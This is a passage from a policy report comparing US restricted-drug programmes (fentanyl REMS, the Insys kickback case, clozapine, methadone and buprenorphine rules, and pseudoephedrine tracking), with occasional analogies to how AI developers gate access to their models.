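Nobody appears to have published a comparison of diversion before and after more pharmacies could dispense the drug. The 2017 figures from Strunc and colleagues postdate the generic approval but cover only Jazz's single pharmacy, so they cannot show whether diversion changed. Generics also may not have gone on sale as soon as they were approved, since Jazz had been fighting their makers in court over patents. *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science* reports that the plan for assessing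 the generic programme contains 71 items, against 22 for the antipsychotic clozapine, so the comparison is not missing for lack of required paperwork.

A useful comparison would apply one definition of diversion to every programme and count incidents per bottle. Researchers would also have to ask illicit users where they got their supply, because a blood test cannot distinguish stolen Xyrem from homemade GHB. Without such a study, the FDA relied on the programme's design and on experience with switch systems elsewhere, including the one for fast-acting fentanyl, to conclude that several pharmacies would be as safe as one.

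## Fast-acting fentanyl and clozapine: certifying every prescriber

The fentanyl programme that helped persuade the FDA to allow more sodium oxybate pharmacies had a poor record. It covered transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF), which comes as tablets, lozenges and sprays that deliver the drug through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved these products only for sudden spikes of pain in cancer patients who already take other opioids around the clock. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times stronger than morphine, and a dose that such a patient tolerates can stop the breathing of someone not used to opioids. The programme therefore had to control which patients got the drug as well as which doctors prescribed it.

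### The test and the signature

The FDA approved a shared programme for all makers of fast-acting fentanyl (TIRF) in December 2011, and it opened the following March. *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked. To prescribe to outpatients, a doctor had to study training material, pass a knowledge test and sign an enrolment form, and repeat these steps every two years. The doctor and patient then signed an agreement about the risks. Patients could fill up to three prescriptions in the first ten working days while the programme waited for the signed agreement.

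Pharmacies also had to enrol, name a pharmacist to train the staff and connect their computers to the programme. When a prescription arrived, the system checked that the doctor, patient and pharmacy were all enrolled. In hospitals, only the pharmacy had to enrol.

The electronic check did not establish whether the patient was already taking opioids, and the programme relied on the doctor's word for that. The original agreement had the doctor declare, "My patient is opioid tolerant," which meant the patient had taken at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer. Manufacturers and some enrolled doctors complained that the requirement restricted clinical judgement, and the FDA soon changed the declaration to say only that the doctor understood the definition of tolerance. A doctor could sign the new version truthfully and still prescribe fentanyl to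 someone who had never taken an opioid.

### What the insurance claims showed

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) gives the best account of the results. It draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained through a freedom of information request, including the manufacturers' yearly reports from 2012 to 2017 and the agency's replies. By the five-year report, 8,151 prescribers, 42,665 pharmacies and 42,164 patients had enrolled.

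In the manufacturers' surveys, certified prescribers seemed to know the rules. After one year, 87% knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance, and after five years 92% did. But insurance claims, which record the opioids each patient had collected beforehand, showed that many patients who received the drugs were not opioid-tolerant. In December 2015 the manufacturers reported the share as 51% (12,916 of 25,322 patients), and a later analysis put it between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product.

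The surveys were weak evidence. The manufacturers paid each respondent $125, but only about 6% of the prescribers they contacted over five years responded, and careful doctors may have been more willing to take part. Even a perfect score would show only that a doctor knew the rule. In the four-year survey, 34% of prescribers said they gave the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. This was legal, because American doctors may prescribe a medicine for an unapproved use, but it went against their training for the programme.

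Claims data have a different weakness, which is that patients who paid cash for earlier opioids, or received them in hospital, can look non-tolerant. The result also depends on how tolerance is defined. The 51% figure includes every patient who had not filled a prescription for at least seven continuous days of sufficient opioids immediately before the fentanyl. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, used a looser test on claims from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people. They counted patients as tolerant if their average dose had been high enough over any of several periods, from one week to 90 days. By that test, about 30% of patients starting TIRFs before the programme lacked known tolerance.

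Fleischman and colleagues also provide the best evidence that certification did some good. When the programme began, the share of new patients without known tolerance fell by 22.5%, a relative drop that would take 30% down to about 23%. It kept falling until the study ended in 2014, though other changes in opioid prescribing may explain some of this. But the programme also seems to have deterred doctors from treating the patients it was meant to serve. Total TIRF prescribing dropped by 27% at first, and the drop was almost the same for patients with cancer as for those without.

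Opioids that had no compulsory training offer a rough comparison. The 2020 study *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* examined 153,385 episodes of treatment with drugs labelled only for tolerant patients, including certain long-acting opioids. More than half of the patients had no evidence of tolerance in their claims or health records. The studies used different data, so we cannot use them to rank the programmes, but compulsory certification did not make fentanyl prescribing obviously safer.

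### Four years of requests for better data

The FDA had warning signs by the end of 2013. The table lists each of the manufacturers' reports alongside the agency's main response, based on the documents that Rollman and colleagues obtained.

| Manufacturers' report | Finding | FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 39% of surveyed prescribers used TIRFs for chronic non-cancer pain | August 2014: track prescriptions to non-tolerant patients and ask doctors why they prescribe outside the approved use |
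| December 2014 | 37% did so; the makers had not added the question about reasons | August 2015: analyse insurance claims, and add the question |
| December 2015 | 51% of patients were not tolerant | November 2016: provide more detail, by product |
| December 2016, with a supplement | 34.6% to 55.4% were not tolerant, depending on the product | December 2017: the programme is missing its overall goal; validate the method |

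Each response took seven to eleven months, so the manufacturers had little time to act on it before their next report was due. The FDA had good reason to want better data, since the early reports were based mostly on surveys. But while it waited, it could have restored the original declaration of tolerance, which would have put almost no burden on a doctor who was prescribing properly.

Under the programme, the manufacturers could warn, suspend or remove a doctor for violations such as prescribing to a non-tolerant patient. They looked for violations in call-centre reports, programme records and similar sources. Through the five-year report, they recorded no prescriptions to non-tolerant patients and removed no prescribers for making them, although their own claims analysis had identified nearly 13,000 such patients. They recorded none because their routine monitoring could not detect the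 violation that mattered most.

*FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, a 2020 review by the health department's inspector general, cites 291 deaths associated with TIRFs in the manufacturers' data for the four-year report. As many as 57% of these deaths may have involved unapproved uses. The FDA also found that rates of abuse, adjusted for the amount prescribed, rose after the programme began.

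The inspector general blamed poor data for much of the delay, but also found that the FDA had limited power to make manufacturers comply. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA’s Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) adds that combining data from several companies can hide a problem with one company's product. Insys Therapeutics was the clearest example.

### Insys: bribing certified prescribers

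Insys began selling Subsys, a fentanyl spray used under the tongue, in March 2012, the month the shared programme opened. Only enrolled prescribers could prescribe it to outpatients. Insys executives paid some of them to prescribe more, according to *United States v. Simon* (2021), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld five executives' convictions for racketeering conspiracy.

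Insys ranked doctors from 1 to 10 by how much they already prescribed, and told its sales staff to concentrate on those at the top. Most of the prescribers in its database were pain specialists, not cancer doctors. Insys then hired prescribers to give talks about Subsys for $1,000 to $3,000 each, often to an audience of friends or to nobody. Executives stopped booking speakers whose prescriptions brought in less than twice their fees. Inside the company, people called prescribers who openly accepted this deal "whales".

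Insurers were a second check, since they paid for Subsys only when a patient had cancer and had tried other drugs. Insys set up an office to request approval on doctors' behalf. Its staff learned which answers got approval, such as "history of cancer" for patients who no longer had the disease. The approval rate rose from about a third to about two-thirds during the office's pilot phase.

The First Circuit's *United States v. Clough* (2020) describes one prescriber's part in the scheme. Christopher Clough, a physician assistant at a New Hampshire pain clinic, wrote his first Subsys prescription in June 2013 and asked to become a paid speaker the same day. He wrote 32 more in July, almost all above the recommended starting dose. Over the next year or so he earned about $49,000 for talks, and when nobody came, he forged colleagues' signatures on the attendance sheets. Some of his patients became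 addicted. A jury convicted him of taking kickbacks, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

No knowledge test could have stopped this, because a bribed prescriber can give the right answers. Clough's prescribing record would have been a better warning, because he had rarely prescribed fast-acting fentanyl before, yet within weeks he was among its heaviest prescribers. Insys watched prescriptions closely enough to notice such a change. Its sales staff received an alert whenever a doctor chose one of the two lowest doses, and had 24 hours to report why. Those alerts would not have shown whether a patient was opioid-tolerant, but they show that a manufacturer could question a doctor quickly when its revenue depended on the answer. The shared programme left the policing of doctors to companies that earned more when doctors prescribed more. An AI developer that charges verified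 customers by usage has a similar conflict of interest when deciding whether to investigate one of them.

Fleischman and colleagues found that total TIRF prescribing in Medicare began to recover about a year after the programme started and returned nearly to its old level, although fewer people were prescribing. This shows that a gate can reduce the number of approved users without reducing the total amount they use. Insys's marketing may have contributed to the recovery, which coincided with the rise of Subsys, but the timing doesn't prove that bribery caused it.

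Insys agreed in 2019 to pay $225 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, and its operating subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to mail fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Insys Therapeutics Agrees to Enter $225 Million Global Resolution*. Five whistleblower lawsuits led to the civil part of the settlement. The earliest dates from 2013, when the manufacturers' reports had not yet identified any improper prescriptions.

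### Proof of tolerance with every prescription

The FDA announced in March 2019 that it would tighten the programme, and approved the new rules in December 2020. The rules, set out in FDA's *Questions and Answers*, required doctors to document a patient's opioid tolerance with each outpatient prescription and enrol the patient in a registry that tracked overdoses and abuse. The pharmacy had to verify tolerance for itself, by checking its own records or a state prescription database or by calling the doctor, before the programme would authorise the sale.

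The first version lacked this check, in which a second person compared the doctor's statement with evidence that the doctor did not control. It took effect on March 29, 2021, more than five years after the manufacturers reported the 51% figure. Even then, the FDA chose not to make the programme enforce the cancer restriction. It had explained in 2018 that the programme was meant to ensure that patients were opioid-tolerant, not necessarily to prevent unapproved uses. The inspector general worried that dropping "only to appropriate patients" from the programme's goals would encourage such uses.

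The change also disrupted legitimate treatment. Every outpatient prescriber and every pharmacy had to complete new training and certify again. FDA acknowledged in *Changes to the TIRF REMS Implemented on March 29, 2021* that some of them had trouble doing so, which made it hard for some patients to fill their prescriptions. The manufacturers added staff and hours to the programme's call centre.

There was little time to learn whether the stricter check worked, because the manufacturers stopped producing all TIRF medicines on September 30, 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them. The FDA said it had not asked them to stop. The programme's burden may have contributed to the decline in use, but its effect can't be separated from those of the Insys prosecutions and the broader fall in opioid prescribing. The remaining patients had to switch to other treatments, even if a TIRF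 had been the best choice for them.

### Clozapine: no drug without a blood count

Clozapine is the main medicine for schizophrenia that has not improved on other drugs, and also reduces suicidal behaviour. In a small number of patients it causes severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, which can be fatal. Regular blood tests can catch this early. American patients had one every week for the first six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that.

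The clozapine programme is useful evidence on burden and access because it placed several checks between seriously ill people and a drug for which many had no good substitute. It offers no evidence about diversion, since few people want clozapine for pleasure or resale. According to *Pragmatic applications of implementation science frameworks to regulatory science*, the shared programme that the FDA approved in 2015 required certified prescribers and pharmacies, evidence that conditions for safe use were met, patient monitoring and a patient registry. A missing blood count could therefore delay treatment even when the patient was well.

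In November 2021 the manufacturers moved the clozapine programme to a new system. Prescribers and pharmacies had to recertify, and prescribers had to re-enrol their patients. Pharmacies also lost the automatic check built into their ordinary software and had to get authorisation through a website or by phone. Mass recertification had caused problems in the fentanyl programme less than eight months earlier, and the clozapine programme had far more patients.

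The system opened on November 15, and callers soon overwhelmed the phone lines. Four days later, the FDA said it would not act against pharmacists who dispensed clozapine without the authorisation. It warned that stopping the drug abruptly could cause serious complications, which for these patients can include a return of psychosis. The agency had decided that interrupting the supply was more dangerous than dispensing without the electronic check, and it never resumed enforcing the authorisation rule.

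The registry may also have kept some patients from starting clozapine. American psychiatrists have long prescribed the drug to far fewer people than could benefit from it, and many named the registry and its paperwork as a reason. The registry probably accounts for only part of the shortfall, because frequent blood draws deter patients with or without a registry, and clozapine has other serious side effects, including heart inflammation and dangerous constipation.

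In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the programme was no longer necessary for safe use. In February 2025 the agency told doctors and pharmacies that it no longer expected them to take part, and in June it formally ended the programme. It accepted that the risk of neutropenia remained, and kept the recommended blood tests in the prescribing information. It argued that the drug's benefits would outweigh its risks without the programme, and that ending it would reduce the burden on the health system and improve access.

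That reasoning is persuasive for clozapine because doctor and patient both want to avoid the harm. A psychiatrist has good reason to order a blood test even if no pharmacist demands the result. It would be a poor argument for removing a check against diversion, where the person being checked may want the harmful outcome or be paid to ignore it. Whether the FDA was right depends on the rates at which patients start clozapine and develop severe neutropenia, which researchers can track from 2025 onwards. A simple before-and-after comparison would understate any effect, because pharmacies could already dispense without authorisation from 2021.

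### Delay, paperwork and privacy

Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed 63 patients and caregivers about four medicines in other restricted-drug programmes: sodium oxybate, the multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease drug natalizumab, the lung drug riociguat and the epilepsy drug vigabatrin. Thirty-four of the interviewees (54%) described difficulties getting their medicine that were unrelated to insurance. One patient waited almost a month for riociguat while she and her doctor signed forms and she looked for a certified pharmacy. Another could not get natalizumab infusions without changing doctors, because her specialist did not belong to the programme.

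When asked how the programme had affected their decision to take the drug, 86% of interviewees said it had made no difference or had reassured them. About a quarter found the requirements excessive, and 17% called the enrolment forms wordy, overwhelming or vague. Nearly a third thought the programme existed to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor, which suggests that its safety purpose was poorly explained.

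The 31 physicians in Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues (2023), *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*, disagreed about how much work the paperwork took. One said the natalizumab forms took 60 seconds, while another said the vigabatrin programme doubled the work. Most thought the programmes had little effect on how they practised, because they would have ordered the same tests anyway. One pointed out that the natalizumab programme recorded that a test had taken place but not whether anyone had done it properly.

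Several of these doctors thought the programmes were most useful for non-specialists, who might see only one or two patients with a rare disease in a year. Non-specialists probably also find the programmes hardest to manage. Of the 31 physicians, 28 worked at academic medical centres, and some relied on staff to handle the forms. A small practice has to learn the same procedure with less help and for fewer patients, so it has more reason to send patients elsewhere or choose another drug.

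Both groups worried about privacy. The natalizumab enrolment form allowed a patient's doctor, pharmacy and insurer to pass medical records to the manufacturer, Biogen. Some patients were happy to share information that might make the drug safer, while others wanted to know how long the company would keep it and whether they could withdraw consent. One riociguat patient disliked the sharing but agreed to it because refusing would have meant going without the medicine.

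These interviews almost certainly understate wrongful exclusion, because they included only patients who had used the drug within the previous two years and doctors who had prescribed it.

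## Methadone clinics and the buprenorphine waiver: two gates for similar medicines

Counting the people a gate shuts out requires a survey that includes those who never got treatment, and the US government runs one that covers opioid addiction. Reason's *This Congress has one last chance to unlock methadone treatment* (2026) cites its latest results, which show that about 4 million Americans aged 12 or over had opioid use disorder, the medical name for opioid addiction, in 2025. Of these, 15.7% (about 623,000) said they had received medication for it. The survey probably misses many patients, because *Medications for the Treatment of Opioid Use Disorder* (2024), from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that certifies methadone clinics, counts over 650,000 in those clinics alone in 2023. *Buprenorphine Access in Rural and Urban Areas*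 (Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the share receiving medication at about one in four. Even by that figure, most people with the disorder go without medication, though some may not want it.

Methadone and buprenorphine, the two most effective medicines for opioid addiction, are themselves opioids. They hold off withdrawal and craving, but patients can also sell them. American law has restricted the two drugs differently. Patients can get methadone for addiction only from approved clinics, often under daily supervision. Doctors needed training and a waiver to prescribe buprenorphine from their own offices until Congress abolished the waiver at the end of 2022.

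### A more dangerous drug and a safer one

Methadone activates the brain's opioid receptors fully, so its effect keeps growing with the dose and can stop a person's breathing. Buprenorphine activates them only partly, and above a certain dose its effect stops growing, which makes a fatal overdose less likely. This difference is a medical justification for methadone's stricter access rules.

Buprenorphine is not always a good substitute for methadone, however. It can cause sudden withdrawal in people who have recently taken fentanyl, and patients tend to stop taking it sooner. In a 2024 study that Reason cites, half of the people starting methadone had left treatment by 66 days, while half of those starting buprenorphine had left by 30 days. A 2025 analysis estimated that buprenorphine's lower death rate during treatment did not make up for the patients who dropped out. Someone who can reach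 a buprenorphine prescriber but not a methadone clinic may therefore still be unable to get the medicine that would work for them.

These differences limit comparison of the two gates. If methadone does more harm outside treatment, the cause may be the drug rather than the clinic system. A closer comparison is between methadone for addiction and methadone for pain, which doctors may prescribe and ordinary pharmacies may dispense. SAMHSA's *42 CFR Part 8 Final Rule*, a set of answers to common questions, says that misuse, diversion and harm are more likely with methadone prescribed for pain than for addiction. This is evidence for the clinic system, but pain patients may have less tolerance to opioids, and SAMHSA was defending its own rules.

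### The clinic and the waiver

Any organisation can apply to run a methadone clinic, so the gate is a demanding form of identity verification. The applicant needs accreditation from a non-profit body or state agency approved by SAMHSA, with an expert inspection every three years. It also needs SAMHSA's certification and a special registration with the DEA. Some states add conditions such as proof of local need, approval from local government or a pharmacist on site (R Street Institute, 2025).

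Once a clinic is open, eCFR's *Federal Opioid Use Disorder treatment standards* require it to keep a written plan to prevent diversion, make a good-faith effort to find out whether each patient is enrolled elsewhere, and give each patient at least eight random drug tests a year. Traditionally, patients came up to six days a week and swallowed the dose in front of staff. A clinic thus checks both who receives the drug and what happens to each dose, which a pharmacy cannot do.

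States can also make it harder to stay in treatment. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Overview of Opioid Treatment Program Regulations by State* (2022) found that 23 states imposed a set counselling schedule. In Oklahoma, patients moved through five phases and had to attend a fixed number of sessions in each to earn more take-home doses. Federal rules now allow patients to receive the medicine even if they refuse counselling, and Pew cites evidence that the medicine can work without it.

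The buprenorphine waiver regulated prescribers and placed few requirements on patients. According to *At a Crossroads*, a history of the waiver, a 2006 law raised the cap on patients per prescriber from 30 to 100 after the prescriber's first year, and a 2016 rule raised the maximum to 275. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants became eligible in 2016 if they took 24 hours of training, compared with eight for doctors. In April 2021 the health department dropped the training requirement for prescribers with no more than 30 patients.

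With a waiver, a doctor wrote an ordinary prescription, and the patient collected the drug from a pharmacy and took it at home. The patient cap limited how much one careless or corrupt prescriber could supply to the illegal market. Anthropic's limit on Red Team users similarly restricts what one dishonest firm can leak. But the cap applied equally to careful doctors, who had to turn away new patients once they reached it.

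### Who could reach treatment

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) mapped both kinds of provider in 2022, the waiver's last year. The table uses figures from its report, *Medicare and Medicaid Enrollees in Many High-Need Areas May Lack Access*. Medicaid is the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

| 2022 | Methadone clinics | Office-based buprenorphine providers |
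|---|---|---|
| Number in the country | 1,995 | 137,744 |
| Counties with none | 78% | 19% |
| Treated at least one Medicare patient | 77% | 28% |
| Treated at least one Medicaid patient (excluding Florida) | 77% | 38% |

Buprenorphine providers were available in far more places than methadone clinics. But the number of providers overstates the waiver's advantage, because a clinic exists to treat addiction and may have hundreds of patients, while a doctor with a waiver may have had few or none. The low percentages of providers who saw Medicare or Medicaid patients do not prove that the rest were inactive, since some will have treated people with private insurance. But the inspector general also recommended that the government build a list of *active* buprenorphine providers, which suggests that officials did not have a reliable one.

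Only 6% of physicians, 9% of nurse practitioners and 5% of physician assistants had a waiver before the repeal, according to *Changes in Buprenorphine Prescribing in Community Health Centers*. Many specialists would have no reason to treat addiction, so these percentages would be low even under a perfectly designed waiver system.

Distance burdens methadone patients more than paperwork does. Harris, Long and colleagues (2025) say in *Methadone-involved overdose deaths in urban and rural communities* that rural patients often drive 45 minutes each way. At that distance, six visits a week take nine hours of driving. R Street Institute's *Why Opioid Treatment Program Locations Matter* adds that clinics usually dispense during limited hours, so patients have to fit jobs and childcare around them.

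Federal rules also provide for waiting lists. If a clinic cannot offer a patient its full services within 14 days, it may give them the medicine alone for up to 180 days. Buprenorphine patients can face waits too. R Street Institute's *How Maryland is expanding access to addiction treatment* describes delays and scarce appointments in the state in 2026, more than three years after the waiver ended.

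### Diversion by people who could not get in

Most people who buy these medicines illicitly are already dependent on opioids. The Swedish study *Long-term self-treatment with methadone or buprenorphine as a response to barriers* summarises earlier research in which users gave largely practical reasons, such as avoiding withdrawal, staying off heroin or treating pain. R Street Institute's *Impact of Decriminalizing Buprenorphine Diversion* concludes that most use of diverted buprenorphine is self-medication.

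Diverted buprenorphine often comes from friends. *Examining buprenorphine diversion through a harm reduction lens* reports that patients share it with people in withdrawal, including partners who have no prescription, though some patients sell it for profit. Many buyers would probably prefer a prescription, which can be cheaper and more reliable.

Some illicit buprenorphine use is recreational rather than self-treatment. *How Motivations for Using Buprenorphine Products Differ From Using Opioid Analgesics*, a study of online discussions, found that people fairly often mentioned taking buprenorphine to get high, and warned against blaming all illicit use on a lack of treatment. The discussions came from forums for recreational users, which would make that motive look more common than it is. Interviews may understate it, since someone who admits to an illegal purchase has reason to offer a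 sympathetic explanation. Neither source gives a reliable estimate of the share of illicit use that is recreational.

Still, these findings change how to read a diversion count. The worked example at the start counted leaks and wrongful exclusions separately, and a stricter gate reduced leaks but increased wrongful exclusions. With addiction medicines, some of the people whom the gate excludes buy the leaked doses, so a stricter gate can increase demand for diverted doses even while it reduces the supply. A security researcher whom an AI company turns away could likewise buy a resold account.

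Diverted doses can still do harm. *The nature of methadone diversion in England* cites research linking diverted methadone to fatal poisonings. Buprenorphine carries less of that risk, but a person who takes it too soon after fentanyl and goes into withdrawal may later refuse it from a doctor. At least one observational study, however, linked earlier use of diverted buprenorphine to staying in treatment longer, perhaps because people who had already tried to treat themselves were more motivated. Some local and state governments have removed the penalties for possessing diverted buprenorphine, a policy that would be harder to defend for methadone.

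### Methadone deaths after clinics relaxed supervision

In March 2020, SAMHSA let clinics send stable patients home with up to 28 days of methadone and less stable patients with up to 14, if their state agreed, to keep patients out of crowded waiting rooms. The agency made the change permanent in 2024. A clinic may now give a patient up to seven days of take-home doses during the first two weeks of treatment, up to 14 days from day 15, and up to 28 days from day 31. Its medical staff decide how much to send home based on factors such as attendance, safe storage and any known recent diversion.

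If supervision had been preventing many deaths, methadone deaths should have risen once it loosened, and at first glance they did. The table adds up Harris and colleagues' figures for six types of county for the 27 months on each side of the change.

| Overdose deaths involving methadone | January 2018 to March 2020 | April 2020 to June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fentanyl or a similar synthetic opioid | 2,168 | 4,004 | +85% |
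| Without | 4,338 | 4,085 | −6% |
| All | 6,506 | 8,089 | +24% |

Deaths that also involved fentanyl account for the entire net increase, and fentanyl was spreading through the illicit drug supply at the time. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because methadone deaths were already falling before 2020 and might have fallen by more than 6% without the change. The fentanyl row also includes anyone who died after mixing diverted take-home methadone with fentanyl.

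Death certificates also do not establish which of the listed drugs was mainly responsible, or whether methadone came from a clinic or was prescribed for pain. Across the whole period, methadone appeared in 3.6% of drug overdose deaths. Leaks from clinics can therefore explain only a small part of American overdose deaths, probably much less than 3.6%.

The timing also counts against take-home doses as the main cause. *Racial, Ethnic, and Sex Differences in Methadone-Involved Overdose Deaths* found that monthly methadone deaths jumped by about 115 in April 2020 and then resumed their decline. Harris and colleagues expected even quick clinics to need four to six weeks to implement the new policy, so the jump came very early for the policy to have caused it. The jump coincided with the first lockdowns, which disrupted treatment and left more people using drugs alone.

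Researchers disagreed about how to separate the take-home policy's effect on deaths from that of the fentanyl wave. *U.S. states opting out of expanded methadone take-home policies and associated mortality* (Roy, Buonora and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies. One national study measured methadone deaths as a share of all opioid overdose deaths and found no increase. But a surge in fentanyl deaths can lower that share even while methadone deaths are rising, so the result is weak evidence of safety. Another national study did find an increase, but it did not account for the general rise in overdoses early in the pandemic.

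Other researchers used non-methadone overdoses to estimate what would have happened anyway. Harris and colleagues checked whether methadone and non-methadone deaths had risen and fallen together before 2020, as they should have if both respond to the same forces. They found no correlation in any type of county, so they rejected the comparison and analysed methadone deaths with and without fentanyl separately.

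Comparing states avoids some of these problems, because fentanyl was spreading in states with either policy. *Methadone Take-Home Policies and Associated Mortality* (Harris, 2024) found no increase in methadone deaths in states that allowed the extra doses compared with states that did not. Roy and colleagues studied Ohio, Indiana and Florida, which allowed the extra doses and later reversed the policy. They found no detectable fall in methadone deaths there compared with 16 states that kept it.

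Roy and colleagues conclude that take-home doses are safe at the population level, a stronger claim than their data support. The three states provided only 12 quarters of data after withdrawing. After adjusting for other overdoses, the result is compatible with anything from 0.13 fewer methadone deaths per 100,000 people each quarter to 0.11 more. The national rate was only about 0.3, so the study could have missed a change of more than a third in either direction.

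Harris and colleagues also found a possible warning sign in counties around small towns of 10,000 to 50,000 people. Methadone deaths there had been declining but stopped declining after the change, while the trend in the centres of large cities improved. The other four types of county showed no significant change in trend. Small-town patients have the most to gain from fewer trips, so the finding better supports watching those counties closely than bringing back daily visits.

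Together, the studies make a large rise in deaths from take-home methadone unlikely, but a small one remains possible, and any such harm must be weighed against the deaths that better treatment prevents. Psychiatric News' *When Is the Right Time to Switch Patients to Take-Home Methadone?* (2026) reports on more than 40,000 patients in British Columbia. Among those with earlier opioid treatment, starting take-home doses five to 24 weeks after reaching a stable dose cut the share who left treatment within 78 weeks from 66% to 60%, and the share who died from 9% to 8%. Starting within the first four weeks reduced dropout by only 2%. Doctors chose who could take doses home, so even after statistical adjustment, those patients may have been at lower risk to begin with. The results support close supervision at the start and much less later.

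States may still keep stricter rules than the federal government, and clinics may be more cautious than their state requires. Harris and colleagues note a trend back towards restrictive dosing in New York. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Are Increasing Access to Methadone Clinics* (2026) describes other states becoming less restrictive.

### After the waiver ended

On December 29, 2022, Congress removed the buprenorphine waiver requirement and its patient caps. Any clinician whose ordinary DEA registration covered buprenorphine could then prescribe it for addiction, subject to state law. If the waiver requirement had been the main obstacle, prescribing should have risen sharply.

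Baldwin and colleagues found that the rate at which pharmacies dispensed buprenorphine rose from 2019 to 2021 and then declined through 2025. The decline began before the waiver was repealed, and the repeal did not reverse it. The number of patients per prescriber also fell. This could mean that more clinicians were each treating a few patients, as supporters of repeal had hoped, or that existing prescribers were losing patients.

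Prescription counts exaggerate the decline somewhat. According to *10% of Rural ERs Adopted Buprenorphine Treatment by 2025*, a summary of the CDC's data, the average prescription in urban counties grew from 17.6 to 22.6 days' supply, so pharmacies could fill about 22% fewer prescriptions and still dispense the same number of days of medicine. But Baldwin and colleagues also found that fewer people in urban counties were starting buprenorphine and that patients everywhere were less likely to stay on it, and longer prescriptions cannot explain either change.

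Local studies found that removing the formal barrier had little effect. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* examined communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio after the health department relaxed the training rule in 2021. Only the Massachusetts communities gained patients compared with the earlier trend, and by May 2022 they had gained 66, or 1.7%. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found that a steady decline in prescriptions from emergency physicians levelled off after the full repeal, but prescriptions did not increase. The study cannot show that the repeal stopped the decline.

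The effect was small partly because many clinicians who had the waiver were already prescribing little. They faced other obstacles, which remained. HHS OIG's *Medicare and Medicaid Enrollees in Many High-Need Areas May Lack Access* (2024) names low Medicaid payments, insurers that require approval in advance, and poor public information about where to find a provider. Fentanyl has also made buprenorphine harder to start because of the risk of sudden withdrawal, and doctors who have never managed that risk may be reluctant to start patients on the drug.

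Support at work seems to affect whether clinicians prescribe buprenorphine. *The potential impact of clinical decision support* reports that 64% of primary care clinicians without a waiver said they would be more likely to prescribe it if conditions in their practice changed, for example with software to guide them through treatment, though some might not follow through. In one network of community health centres, more than a third of clinicians did prescribe buprenorphine in 2021, while the waiver was still in force, although the records did not show whether every patient was receiving it for addiction.

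Most clinicians without a waiver had therefore not been waiting to prescribe, and the low number of waivers had exaggerated how many the requirement was holding back. The waiver may also have done harm that its repeal could not quickly undo, since for two decades it marked addiction treatment as outside ordinary medicine, and doctors who did not prescribe buprenorphine gained no experience with it. This is plausible, but the prescribing data cannot separate this effect from the effects of low pay or a lack of interest.

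In late 2026 Congress was considering a bill that would let certain addiction specialists prescribe methadone for addiction and let community pharmacies dispense it. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports the bill, there are roughly 60,000 retail pharmacies and 2,110 methadone clinics. Given what followed the repeal of the buprenorphine waiver, it would be unwise to expect many specialists to start prescribing at once. But even a few could spare many patients the drive to a clinic, which buprenorphine patients never had to make. Methadone is also more dangerous than buprenorphine, and the Canadian results are a reason to keep supervising doses for the first weeks of treatment.

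## Cold medicine and methamphetamine: identity checks against prescriptions

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold and allergy remedies, allows a closer comparison than methadone and buprenorphine do, because American states restricted the same product in different ways. It differs from methamphetamine, a powerful and addictive stimulant, by only one oxygen atom, which amateurs can remove with household chemicals. Most states checked buyers' identity and limited how much each person could buy, but Oregon (from July 2006) and Mississippi (from July 2010) required a prescription.

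A doctor is roughly comparable to a developer that picks its partners. The comparison is inexact because any patient can ask for a prescription, but a doctor can judge whether the patient has a good reason to want the drug. A shop assistant can't learn that from a driving licence.

### The shared log

In 2004, police across the country reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents, a count that includes dumped waste and equipment as well as working labs. States began to restrict sales of cold medicine that year, and a federal law followed in 2006. *Drug Control* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, sets out the federal rules. Shops had to keep the medicine out of customers' reach, check photo identification and record each sale. Nobody could buy more than 3.6 grams a day or 9 grams in 30 days. Incidents fell to about 7,000 in 2007,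 and officials attributed most of the fall to the new restrictions.

By 2010 the total had more than doubled, to over 15,000. Methamphetamine makers had switched to a method that used less pseudoephedrine and required only a plastic bottle, and they had begun to collect the medicine from many buyers, a practice called smurfing. Paper records did little to stop this, because a pharmacy could not see what a customer had bought at other pharmacies. States therefore adopted electronic logs, mostly the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which checks each purchase against a shared database and signals the clerk to refuse any that exceeds the limit. The medicine's manufacturers pay for NPLEx. *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse* (Freeman, Talbert and Troske, 2016) reports that 32 states required electronic tracking by 2016.

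The table combines GAO's lab counts with the 2014 figures from Freeman and colleagues, and includes three neighbours of the prescription states.

| State and rule | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky (tracking from 2008) | 616 | 310 | 743 | 1,758 | 468 |
| Oklahoma (tracking from 2006) | 329 | 114 | 784 | 1,006 | 209 |
| Tennessee (tracking from 2006) | 1,751 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,326 | 961 |
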